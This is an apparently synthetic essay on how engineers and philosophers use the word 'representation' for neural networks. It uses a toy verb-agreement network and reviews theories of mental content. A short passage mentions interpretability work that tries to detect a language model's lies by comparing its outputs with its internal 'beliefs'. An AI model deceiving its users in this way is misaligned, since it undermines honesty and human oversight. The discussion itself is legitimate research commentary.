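# Representation in artificial neural networks: what engineers and philosophers mean by the word

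## Activations, content and four meanings of "representation"

An engineer who studies language models and a philosopher of mind could both accept the sentence "Layer 12 represents whether the subject is plural" but understand it differently. An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the words of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at a missing word, through many stages of simple arithmetic. Engineers call these stages layers, and they commonly call the numbers a layer produces a representation of the input. Philosophers use the word for thoughts, perceptions and some patterns of brain activity. They usually expect a representation to be about something and to be capable of misrepresenting it.

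Both habits are old. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) traces the modern philosophical debate to Franz Brentano, an Austrian psychologist who held in 1874 that "direction toward an object" distinguishes the mental from everything else. On the engineering side, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread its representation of a concept over many units.

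### From an input to an activation

A network small enough to work through by hand shows what the engineer's word refers to. Suppose that it has to choose between "is" and "are" after a short phrase such as "the boys", and that it receives three numbers about the phrase. The first, x₁, is 1 if the noun ends in -s and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 1 if the word in front of the noun is "a" or "one". The third, x₃, is 1 if the noun appears on a list of irregular plurals such as "men". The middle layer has two units. Each multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

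h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃)

h₂ = max(0, x₁)

The pair (h₁, h₂) is the layer's *activation*, the list of numbers the layer produces for a given input. The network then computes a final score, 2h₁ + 0h₂ − 1, and outputs "are" if the score is above zero and "is" if it is below.

| Phrase | Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Score | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one boy | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | −1 | is |
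| the boys | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | are |
| the men | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | are |
| a bus | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | −1 | is |
| the bus | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | are |

The last row is a mistake, to which the philosophers' sense of the word will return.

The weights in this example are invented. In a real network they start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. If the weight on x₃ began at 0.1 instead of 1, "the men" would give h₁ = 0.1 and a score of −0.8, so the network would wrongly output "is". A training program compares that output with the correct verb, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Here it would raise the weight on x₃, among others. After many such corrections, h₁ is high for "the men" as well as for "the boys", although no engineer specified a unit that goes up with plurals.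 Barez and colleagues write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

A language model differs from this toy mostly in size and in one extra operation, called attention. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces a separate list of numbers for each token. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, each of which produces 768 numbers per token. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". Attention adds a weighted mixture of other tokens' numbers to each token's own, so the activation at the hidden verb can depend on the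 distant "boy" as well as the nearer, misleading "keys".

### Vehicle and content

One can describe the activation (1, 1) completely as two ones, without mentioning plurals. Philosophers call a state described this way a *vehicle*, the physical or computational item that does the representing. Its *content* is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes content as the objects, properties and conditions to which a representation refers. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. Martínez notes that one can discuss vehicles without taking a stand on which contents they carry, or on whether they carry any.

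Strictly, the sentence about layer 12 leaves both the vehicle and the content unspecified. A layer is where vehicles occur, and the vehicle might be one of the 768 numbers or a *direction*, a particular weighted combination of all of them. "Whether the subject is plural" covers two possible contents, plural and singular, and a given activation would have one of them.

Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, more often talk about "features", and they use the word for both activations and their content. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly treat features as parts of the network, connected by weights, but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are in the picture. Elhage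 and colleagues (2022) mainly use "feature" for visual properties such as the colour red, but occasionally for a direction in the space of possible activations.

More recent papers use "feature" in different ways. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, look for "plural noun" features inside a model. In their usage, a second network translates the model's activations into a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, and each entry in the list is a feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) instead defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts the interpretability usage with the older one in traditional machine learning, where features correspond to attributes of the input data. In the toy network, then, "feature"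 could mean x₁, the plurality of the subject, or h₁.

Some of this ambiguity reflects a real dispute. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things that researchers call features, and attributes the ambiguity to disagreement about the right level of analysis. Those are all candidates for the vehicle, and clearer terms would not settle the disagreement. Confusing the vehicle with its content is a separate problem, and an easier one to fix, since using a different word for each is enough. This confusion hides the difference between asking whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy things, which is a question about content, and asking whether single neurons or directions carry that content, which is a question about vehicles. A researcher can answer the second question without being able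 to answer the first. Someone who finds a unit that separates "the boys" from "one boy" has found a vehicle, but may still not know whether it represents plurality or a final -s.

### Four senses of "represents"

Accounts in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science differ on what must hold between an activation and the plurality of the subject for the activation to represent it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary review, sorts these accounts into three levels, which correspond to the information, usable and used senses below. The fourth sense, robust representation, adds a condition that many philosophers insist on.

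In the *information sense*, a state represents X if it depends statistically on X. Layer 12 represents whether the subject is plural if, for at least some activation r that occurs there,

P(plural | r) ≠ P(plural),

so that knowing the activation changes the odds. This asks very little. Both h₁ and h₂ pass, because most nouns that end in -s are plural. Baker and colleagues accept that on this reading any non-constant function of some data represents the data, and a person's heart rate represents excitement. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a definition from Freiesleben that comes close to the same idea: part of a model represents a concept if it activates along with instances of the concept in the input. One oddity is that statistical dependence runs both ways. If the activation represents the plural subject because the two go together, the plural subject has an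 equal claim to represent the activation.

The *usable sense* is narrower. A state represents X if it carries task-relevant information about X, or carries information about X in a format that a later stage could read, or both. Information about the subject's number is task-relevant here because the number determines the form of the verb, but it may not be in a format that a later stage could read. Suppose two units are at (0, 0) or (1, 1) for plural subjects and at (0, 1) or (1, 0) for singular ones. Together, their values fully determine whether the subject is plural. Yet no weighted sum of the two values, with any cut-off, separates plural from singular, because such a sum has the same average over the two plural pairs as over the two singular ones. A later layer would need a further processing step to recover the answer.

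Researchers therefore often test format with a weighted sum. For BERT, the test is whether 768 weights and a constant can make the sum positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, on sentences not used to choose the weights. If they can, the claim about layer 12 is true in the usable sense. The test relies on an assumption about what the rest of the network can do with an activation, and Baker and colleagues stress that usability is always relative to some such assumption.

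In the *used sense*, a state represents X if the system's later processing or behaviour depends on the information the state carries about X. The unit h₂ no longer counts as a representation in this sense. It is easy to read, being 1 for "the boys" and 0 for "one boy", but its outgoing weight is zero, so changing its value does not affect the verb. Lowering h₁ from 1 to 0 for "the boys" does switch the output to "is". Lasri and colleagues make this distinction for language models. They call an encoding spurious if a researcher can extract a property from it but the model does not rely on it, and functional if the model does rely on it.

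The distinction matters at layer 12, BERT's last layer, because the model predicts the hidden verb from the layer-12 activation at the verb's own position. The layer-12 activation at "boy" cannot affect that prediction, even if the noun's grammatical number is easy to read from it. The claim about layer 12 could therefore be true at "boy" in the usable sense but false in the used sense. At the hidden verb, the used sense requires that changing the singular pattern to the plural one should shift probability from "goes" to "go". Replacing the whole activation with random values would show nothing about grammatical number, because it would spoil the choice of verb along with everything else.

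The *robust sense* still requires that the representation be used, but also that it have a *correctness condition*, which is what would have to be true for the representation to be accurate. This condition must not depend on an observer's choice. Shea calls the capacity to misrepresent a key part of what makes content special, partly because misrepresentation can explain behavior. For example, a rat may fail to reach food because its brain activity misrepresents its location and it sets off in the wrong direction.

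The toy network's mistake shows how demanding the addition is, because the same arithmetic fits two descriptions of what went wrong. Given "the bus", the network produces h₁ = 1 and the verb "are". The state h₁ = 1 may have the content that the subject is plural, in which case the network has *misrepresented* the bus, since the state's content does not fit the case. Or its content may be that the noun either ends in -s with no "a" or "one" in front or is an irregular plural. Then h₁ is accurate, and the fault lies in the step from h₁ to the verb.

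Baker and colleagues allow for misrepresentation in the usable and used senses, but there it depends on hypotheses about the system's task. "The bus" is an error if the task is verb agreement, but not if the task is to spot word endings. Martínez uses tree rings to explain why many philosophers want more than this. The number of rings matches a tree's age only if the climate was normal while it grew, and somebody has to decide what counts as normal. If scientists make the corresponding choice for a brain area, their theory describes what its activity represents for scientists, when they wanted to know what it represents for the animal. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly requires misrepresentation to be a failure within the system's own organisation, not just a mismatch judged by an outsider. For the claim about layer 12 to be true in the robust sense,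 some fact about the network must make a "plural" state wrong when it occurs with a singular subject. Candidates include what training rewarded and what later layers do with the state, but philosophers disagree about which facts, if any, can make the state wrong.

### The question between the two fields

No one has to pick a single sense of "representation" for all purposes. An engineer who wants to reuse BERT's activations in another program needs them to be usable and can ignore correctness conditions. It remains unclear whether engineers and philosophers mean different things by the word, where any difference shows up in their work, and whether any conclusion depends on it.

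Two papers suggest different accounts of the gap. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, acknowledge that machine-learning authors sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activation a representation, but presume that people chose the word because they take such patterns to encode information that the network can exploit. If so, engineers mean much of what philosophers mean but have left part of the claim untested. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, are more inclined to see a distinct technical usage that suits engineering well and causes problems only when somebody rests a larger claim on it. Their example is the argument that, because models' activations resemble one another, the models are converging on the structure of reality.

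Some researchers hope to detect a model's lies by comparing its output with what it internally "believes". Williams and colleagues discuss the objection that a state that merely carries information about truth is not yet a belief. The comparison requires at least a state that the model's behaviour depends on in the appropriate way. If "belief" has its ordinary meaning, that state must also be capable of being false.

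## How machine-learning texts use the word

Williams and colleagues presume that engineers mean most of what philosophers mean by "representation", in which case engineers' definitions should require more than a list of numbers. Landau and Keren are inclined to think the word is a separate technical term, in which case the definitions can require very little. Papers from 1986 to 2026 give some support to each view, and a single paper often supports both. Authors tend to call any activation a "representation", but they usually mean something more specific when they write that a unit "represents" edges or plural nouns.

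### From hidden units to raw pixels

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described back-propagation, the method of correcting weights that still trains most neural networks. They wrote that these corrections make the "hidden" units between input and output "come to represent important features of the task domain". The features represented are outside the network. Their book chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, says that a network without hidden units, which maps inputs straight to outputs, has "no internal representation". Hinton, in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, likewise wrote of networks that construct internal representations of their environment.

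This early usage comes close to the used sense, because of the way back-propagation changes a hidden unit. The procedure needs to know how the error E would change if the unit's activity yⱼ changed slightly. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning, give the formula:

∂E/∂yⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ ∂E/∂zₖ

Here wⱼₖ is the weight from unit j to unit k in the next layer, and zₖ is the total input to unit k. If all of unit j's outgoing weights are zero, as they are for h₂ in the toy network, the sum is zero and the training step leaves the unit's incoming weights unchanged. A hidden unit therefore learns to respond to a feature only while its activity affects the output. This does not settle whether the feature is plurality or a final -s. The phrase "come to represent" also does not imply a correctness condition, which the robust sense would need.

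By 2012 the noun had become broader. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, define their subject as learning representations that make it easier to extract useful information when building a classifier or another predictor. This is the usable sense, and the predictor need not belong to the network that produced the activations. But when they explain what the representation of a particular input is, they require only a "pattern of activation", meaning which units respond and how strongly. They also call the output of clustering programs a representation, though they consider it inexpressive. These programs sort inputs into groups and replace each input with a list containing a single 1 to mark its group. Ten units can distinguish only ten kinds of input with this code, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if they switch on and off independently.

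LeCun and colleagues extended the noun "representation" to the raw input. They describe deep learning as a series of transformations from one level of representation to the next, and their lowest level is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Pixels satisfy the information sense because they carry plenty of information about whether a picture shows a dog, though no weighted sum of pixel values could reliably extract it. In the same passage, they use the verb "represent" more narrowly. They write that features in the first learned layer typically represent the presence or absence of edges at particular places and angles, but they do not write that the pixels represent edges, even though the edges can be computed from the pixels.

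Some researchers treat hidden units simply as steps in a computation. Others, as Bengio and colleagues explain, treat them as random variables that stand for unobserved causes of the data, which gives a unit's value a more definite meaning. In their example, a burglar alarm goes off while the owner is on holiday. The owner suspects a burglary, but thinks it less likely after hearing on the radio about a minor earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. An estimate of whether a burglary took place can be wrong, so this seems to be representation in the robust sense. But in this example a person decided which variable stands for burglary. A network that learns its hidden variables from unlabelled data has no such labels, and whoever adds them later also supplies the correctness condition.

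### Stricter definitions in interpretability

Landau and Keren sum up the general machine-learning usage in 2026 as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. This is the usable sense, since the model need not actually use the encoding. Interpretability researchers often add a causal condition. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues define a feature in the used sense, as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to the concept's "presence or expression". Elsewhere in the survey, they call a layer's plain activations "model representations", with no causal condition.

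The phrase "presence or expression" covers two different cases. A plural subject is present in the sentence whatever happens inside the network, so changing an activation can alter only the verb, whereas refusing a request is something the model itself does. Barez and colleagues discuss a single direction that can steer a language model towards or away from refusal, and they caution that other structures may also represent refusal. The direction's content might be that the request is harmful, or the direction might work more like an instruction to refuse. An experiment that only counts refusals cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Their definition identifies vehicles that matter to behaviour but specifies little about their content.

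A paper can also use the word loosely but apply a demanding test. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, call hidden activations representations throughout, and then check whether a formula can reproduce them. They trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The formula assigns a vector to each number and another to each position, multiplies every entry of a number's vector by every entry of its position's vector, and adds up the products, so that 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 give different totals. Across six combinations of network type and task, it accounted for about 94% of the variation in the activations, which measures only how closely the formula's output resembles them. Zhang and McCoy also replaced the real activation with the formula's approximation, and the rest of the network still gave the correct answer 99.97% of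 the time. This result supports a claim in the used sense, because it shows that the formula captures what the later stages need.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the strictest definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They call a pattern of activations a representation only if it carries information about a property, the model uses that information, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. They write "intermediate activations" when they mean just the numbers. Their definition comes closest to the robust sense, although the researcher still chooses the property used to judge whether an activation is mistaken.

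### What makes a representation good

Engineers are more exacting about what makes a representation good. It should be selective, preserving the differences that matter to the task, and invariant, unaffected by those that don't. LeCun and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places can differ greatly in their pixels, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds can look almost identical.

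Information theory turns these two demands into exact definitions. Let X be the input, Y the quantity that the task asks for, and R a representation that the network computes from X. The mutual information I(R;Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about Y. It is above zero exactly when R represents Y in the information sense. Since processing cannot add information about Y that the input lacked, I(R;Y) can never exceed I(X;Y). A representation is *sufficient* for Y if it loses none of that information:

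I(R;Y) = I(X;Y)

A sufficient representation is *minimal* if it retains as little as possible about the input, so that

I(X;R) ≤ I(X;R′) for every sufficient R′.

Engineers who can tolerate losing some information may instead minimise I(X;R) − βI(R;Y), where a larger β gives more weight to the task. This compromise is usually called the information bottleneck.

Suppose that the toy network receives "one boy", "the boys", "the men" and "a bus" equally often, and that Y is whether the noun is plural. Telling the four inputs apart takes 2 bits, and telling plural from singular takes 1.

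| Representation R | I(X;R) in bits | I(R;Y) in bits | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Middle layer (h₁, h₂) | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| h₁ alone | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| h₂ alone | 1 | 0 | No | No |

The raw input is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone cannot distinguish a good representation from an unprocessed one. The results also depend on the mix of inputs. The zero for h₂ arises because one of the two nouns ending in -s is singular, whereas in ordinary English most such nouns are plural. Adding "the bus" to the list means that h₁ is no longer sufficient. "The bus" and "the boys" produce the same input, which therefore doesn't determine number, while the input for "the men" still does. Because h₁ is 1 for all three phrases, it doesn't preserve that difference. If the five phrases are equally common, the input carries 0.57 bits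 about number and h₁ only 0.42.

Neither definition depends on the format of R, since recoding R reversibly leaves both quantities unchanged. For example, two units whose values match for plural subjects and differ for singular ones are sufficient for grammatical number, although they fail the weighted-sum test. Sufficiency and minimality therefore make the information sense more precise but do not capture the usable sense. They also do not provide a correctness condition, because an engineer chose Y and the definitions measure how well R serves that choice.

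Another goal is *disentanglement*, which means giving each factor that produces the data its own part of the activation. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a photograph, which results from light sources and the shapes and materials of objects, factors that tend to vary independently. In a disentangled representation, a change in the lighting alters one part of the activation and leaves the rest alone. Disentangling therefore keeps information that invariance would discard. Bengio and colleagues prefer to disentangle as many factors as possible because engineers often cannot tell in advance what later tasks will need. For example, a minimal representation for recognising dog breeds omits the dog's pose, so it cannot be used to tell whether the dog is lying down.

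Suppose one number, b, describes the breed and another, p, describes the pose. The pair (b, p) is disentangled. The pair (b + p, b − p) contains the same information, and a weighted sum can recover either factor, since half the sum of its entries is b and half their difference is p. But this pair is entangled, because changing the pose changes both entries. Disentanglement therefore requires more than passing the weighted-sum test that researchers often use for the usable sense.

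Disentanglement is also hard to train for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following 2019 work by Locatello and colleagues, note that a program cannot in general disentangle unlabelled data unless its designer assumes something about how the data are structured. For example, if b (breed) and p (pose) vary independently along identical bell curves, then so do b + p and b − p. The statistics alone therefore give no reason to treat breed and pose, rather than their sum and difference, as the real factors. Bengio and colleagues list assumptions that could help, such as that the interesting factors change slowly from one observation to the next, or that only a few of them matter in any one case. These assumptions may be sensible, but the engineer chooses them, and they help determine what each part of the activation stands for.

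Engineers do not agree on what makes a representation good. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis, gives several answers and presents the question as still open.

### A whole model as a representation

Scientists sometimes call an entire trained network a representation, meaning that it represents the phenomenon it models. On this *relational* conception, a model represents its target by resembling or corresponding to it, as a scale model represents a bridge. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) contrasts this with a *functional* conception, on which representations are mechanisms inside a system, such as patterns of activation, that affect its behaviour or help it achieve a goal.

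Duede argues that a deep learning model represents its target in the relational sense, because people interpret its inputs and outputs as quantities in the world, such as a player's height or points per game. Models differ in how far this correspondence extends to their internal parts. In a simple linear regression, nearly every variable corresponds to something that a researcher observed. At the other extreme are lattice gas models, which physicists have used to simulate fluids as points on a two-dimensional grid that change in discrete steps. These models reproduce large-scale flow, but real water has no such grid. Duede holds that scientists are at most justified in treating deep learning models as similarly idealised, since they have no general reason to think that units, layers and weights stand for individual aspects of the target.

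A network could therefore forecast rain well, and so represent the weather, without any unit that represents humidity. Finding one humidity unit would not refute Duede, because he calls a model fine-grained only if a large proportion of its parts have such interpretations. Interpretability research has since made claims about particular parts easier to defend. Barez and colleagues describe methods that extract millions of features from language models, and changing some of those features influences what the models do. They also warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role, and that explanations of internal mechanisms are often incomplete. The general claim that a network's parts mirror its target still lacks support.

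Duede discusses the functional conception more briefly, and considers it trivial that deep learning models are representational in that sense. That is fair for a network as a whole, but not for every activation in it, as the toy network's idle h₂ shows. To avoid confusion, Duede mostly writes "learned transformations" for what goes on inside the network. His argument still holds with that term, which suggests that machine-learning authors could often drop the word "representation" and lose little.

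### Explaining an answer without the word

The verb "represent" is harder to give up than the noun. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) accepts that machine-learning authors often use "representation" as a synonym for "intermediate activation", but argues that they rely on a stronger sense when they explain what a model does. In her invented example, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is given a sentence in which the doctor told the patient "she was unwell", and is asked who was unwell. It outputs "the patient", but when "she" is changed to "he", it outputs "the doctor". A natural hypothesis is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male.

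That hypothesis implies that GPT-3 would have answered differently if it had not represented the doctor as male. Saying that GPT-3 has an intermediate activation at the word "doctor" does not imply this, because it has one at every word and would have one whichever answer it gave. The hypothesis may well be false, but Harding needs only that it could be true or false and that someone could in principle test it. She proposes criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation for doing so. Researchers who try to remove gender bias from a model's internal states implicitly make the same sort of claim.

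A behavioural paraphrase avoids the word "representation", but it mostly redescribes the answers that needed explaining. An example is the statement that GPT-3 tends to link "he" with doctors and "she" with patients. If male doctors are more common than female ones in the training text, that would give a cause, which is useful to anybody choosing the text, but it would not locate the bias within the model. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so its activation at "doctor" cannot depend on a pronoun that comes later. The model might already mark the doctor as male at that point, or it might have no such mark and be more likely to answer "patient" once "she" has appeared. Editing the activation at "doctor" could remove the bias only if the mark is there.

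A causal paraphrase works better. One could say that GPT-3's activation at the word "doctor" lies where activations for men usually lie, and that moving it to where activations for women usually lie, while changing nothing else, would make "the doctor" a more likely answer after "she". This never mentions representation, yet it has the implication Harding wants, and an experimenter could test it. Explanations of this kind can therefore omit the word as long as they keep the information and the causal role, which together make up the used sense. Replacing "represents" with "has an intermediate activation" removes both.

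Harding also considers the possibility that all such explanations are mistaken. Perhaps one can accurately describe a model as arithmetic on long lists of numbers, or as a mapping from inputs to outputs, but not as a series of steps that deal with nouns, verbs or gender. She replies that a sceptic who denies that models represent these properties must already have some idea of what representing them would involve. That is right, but the idea can be simple. The sceptic can accept the causal paraphrase as what the hypothesis means and predict that no experiment will support it.

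Another of Harding's examples tests whether engineers need the robust sense too. BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. In causal terms, the activation at "waltzes" resembles the activations at verbs, and BERT's classification depends on the resemblance. This causal description leaves out the idea that BERT was wrong about the word. The researcher can add that "waltzes" is a noun here, but then the researcher supplies the standard, as with h₁ and "the bus". In the doctor example, there is no fact to be wrong about, because the sentence doesn't say whether the doctor is a man. An engineer can use the causal description to correct BERT's classification, but anyone who claims that BERT itself was mistaken about "waltzes", whatever standard a researcher applies, needs the robust sense.

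## What philosophers require of a representation

BERT itself was mistaken about "waltzes" only if something about BERT, not just a researcher's knowledge of grammar, determines what its activation should have matched. In philosophy, a *theory of content* is an account of what that something could be. In *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, Peter Godfrey-Smith describes the aim as showing how the internal states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact".

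Most of these theories try to explain the content of thoughts without relying on meaning, intention or interpretation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains. A red octagon means "stop" to drivers because people agreed that it would, but thoughts cannot all get their meaning from agreements, since people need thoughts to reach one. Physical causes are the obvious alternative, but they don't by themselves explain how a thought can be false. A person can think there is a fire when there is none, whereas smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire only in the sense that there is no smoke there without fire, and this kind of meaning can never be false.

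### A unit that fires for dogs and for horses in fog

An invented example shows how hard it is to explain error in a representation by what causes it. Suppose a unit in an image network responds to 1,000 pictures as follows.

| Picture shows | Pictures | Unit fires | Unit stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| A horse in fog | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Anything else | 500 | 20 | 480 |
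| All pictures | 1,000 | 480 | 520 |

Most people would say that the unit means "dog" and makes mistakes about horses in fog. A simple rule that might justify this is that a unit means whatever it carries most information about. Let F be whether the unit fires, and C whether the picture fits a candidate content. The mutual information between them is the uncertainty about F, minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows C:

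I(F;C) = H(F) − H(F|C)

For a yes-or-no matter with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The unit fires for 48% of all pictures, so H(F) = H(0.48) = 0.999. It fires for 95% of the dogs and for 100 of the 600 other pictures, or 16.7%. For "dog", then,

H(F|C) = 0.4 × H(0.95) + 0.6 × H(0.167) = 0.4 × 0.286 + 0.6 × 0.650 = 0.505

I(F;C) = 0.999 − 0.505 ≈ 0.49 bits

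The unit fires for 92% of the 500 pictures of dogs and horses in fog, and for 4% of the rest.

H(F|C) = 0.5 × H(0.92) + 0.5 × H(0.04) = 0.5 × 0.402 + 0.5 × 0.242 = 0.322

I(F;C) = 0.999 − 0.322 ≈ 0.68 bits

The rule assigns the wrong content, so the 80 firings for horses in fog no longer count as mistakes. Adjusting for the total information in each question doesn't help. Whether a picture shows a dog amounts to 0.97 bits and the wider question to 1 bit, so the unit supplies 51% of the information in the first and 68% in the second. Widening the content further makes the problem worse. Including the other 20 pictures that make the unit fire raises the information it supplies to 0.80 bits. If the content is "picture that makes this unit fire", the unit supplies the full 0.999 bits and could never be wrong.

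This is the *disjunction problem*, which Jerry Fodor made famous in the 1980s. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins introduces it as a problem for what Fodor called the crude causal theory, the view that a mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it. A similar problem arises because the causal chain has several links. A dog reflects light, the light produces an arrangement of pixels, and the pixels set off the unit, so the unit might instead represent a dog-like arrangement of pixels. Landau and Keren point out that correlation alone does not favour any one link.

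### Which causes count

Fred Dretske, who built the best-known theory of content on information, thought that averages were the wrong place to look. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, argues, one can average how much information a set of messages carries, but not what the messages are about. He therefore defined the content of a single signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

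P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. Nothing less than 1 will do, he argued, because of what happens when signals form a chain. If a message makes an event 91% likely, and the event makes a further event 91% likely, the further event may be less than 90% likely given the message. With a threshold of 90%, information would disappear along the way although every link had passed it on.

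The unit does not meet this standard. When it fires, the probability of a dog is 380/480, or 0.79, and the probability of a dog or a horse in fog is 460/480, or 0.96, so its firing carries neither piece of information. A stricter standard also cannot explain error by itself, because on Dretske's definition information cannot be false. He therefore distinguished the information a state carries now from the information it developed to carry. Suppose the unit was trained on clear photographs until only dogs set it off. Its firing then carried the information that there was a dog, so a later firing for a horse in fog has the content "dog" and is false. Feser (2010) gives the example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. The ring still means that somebody has pressed the button, because the doorbell's function is to indicate that.

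Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning stops and use begins. This is less of a problem for a network, since engineers decide when to stop changing the weights, although many models later go through further rounds of training. His other objection is harder to answer. A horse in fog on the last day of learning would have set off the unit too, so the unit may equally well have learned "dog or horse in fog". Replying that the teacher was teaching it about dogs appeals to the teacher's intentions, which the theory was meant to do without. Godfrey-Smith also concluded, in *Indication and adaptation* (1992), that Dretske's attempt to join correlation to function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. A practical difficulty for networks is that training usually ends with some errors left, so a probability of exactly 1 may never have held.

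Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, from 1999, reverses the conditional probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state represents the kind of thing that most reliably triggers it when the system meets that kind. Dogs set off the unit 95% of the time, horses in fog 80%, and the class that contains both 92%, so the unit represents dogs. Adding horses to the content now lowers the probability. But the theory covers only natural kinds, such as animal species and chemical substances, so it could not apply to a unit for plural subjects. Without that restriction, the content could be dog-like arrangements of pixels, which must trigger the unit at least as reliably as dogs do, since dogs reach it only through them.

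Fodor's own theory ranks causes by how they depend on one another. A state means "dog" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and dogs do not in turn depend on those other causes.
3. The dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. They salivate at a bell only because food made them salivate earlier, but their salivation does not mean "food". On this theory, the image unit means "dog" if horses in fog activate it only because they look like dogs. Breaking the unit's connection with dogs would then break its connection with horses in fog, but not the other way round.

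One could try this in a network by retraining it, but the result would depend on the retraining. If the unit were trained to ignore fur and four legs, it would stop firing for both dogs and horses, whereas training it to ignore only dogs in clear light would leave it still firing for horses in fog. A defender of the theory needs a reason to count only one of these changes as breaking the connection with dogs. Fodor also recognised a problem with the chain of causes. If every dog changed its appearance, dogs would no longer set off the unit, but dog-like arrangements of pixels still would. If those arrangements no longer set it off, dogs wouldn't either. The arrangements are therefore the more basic cause, and the theory seems to imply that the unit means them rather than dogs.

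Another objection, from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that a microelectrode can make neurons fire whether or not dogs ever had any effect on them, which violates the second condition. The same is true of an experimenter who writes a high value into the unit. Adams, Aizawa and others also asked why foxes should set off a brain state only because dogs do, since the state is just some chemistry that many things could cause. The natural answer, that people mistake foxes for dogs, assumes the state already means "dog".

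### What the state is for

Ruth Millikan's *teleosemantics* ties a state's content to its function, with a focus on what happens after the state occurs. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau illustrates her approach with monkeys that climb trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. The monkey that calls is the *producer* and the monkeys that respond are the *consumers*. A call is true when the response would help the consumers survive. A leopard alarm set off by an antelope is false, however often this happens, because the monkeys had no reason to climb a tree.

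Later layers are the consumers of the image unit. If they use its signal to print the label "dog", and printing that label was useful only when a dog was there, the unit means "dog". If they instead use the signal to steer a delivery robot around animals large enough to knock it over, avoiding a horse in fog is as useful as avoiding a dog, and the unit's meaning is closer to "large animal". The unit's 480 firings are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the table could distinguish the two meanings.

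Critics doubt that usefulness determines a single content. Suppose a rabbit has neurons that fire when a dog is near and make it freeze. A rabbit that freezes for anything that looks like a dog will leave just as many offspring, so evolution might have selected sensitivity to look-alikes. Millikan and Karen Neander answered that dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes do not, so dogs explain why the neurons spread. Nicholas Agar replied that the neurons should then mean something like "predator with such-and-such characteristics", since it does not matter to the rabbit that the predator is a dog. Teleosemanticists also disagree about how to choose between contents. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) summarises Neander's view that the state that makes a toad snap at flies represents small, dark, moving objects, because its function is to respond to them. If content instead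 depends on what makes the system that uses the state succeed, it should be closer to "food".

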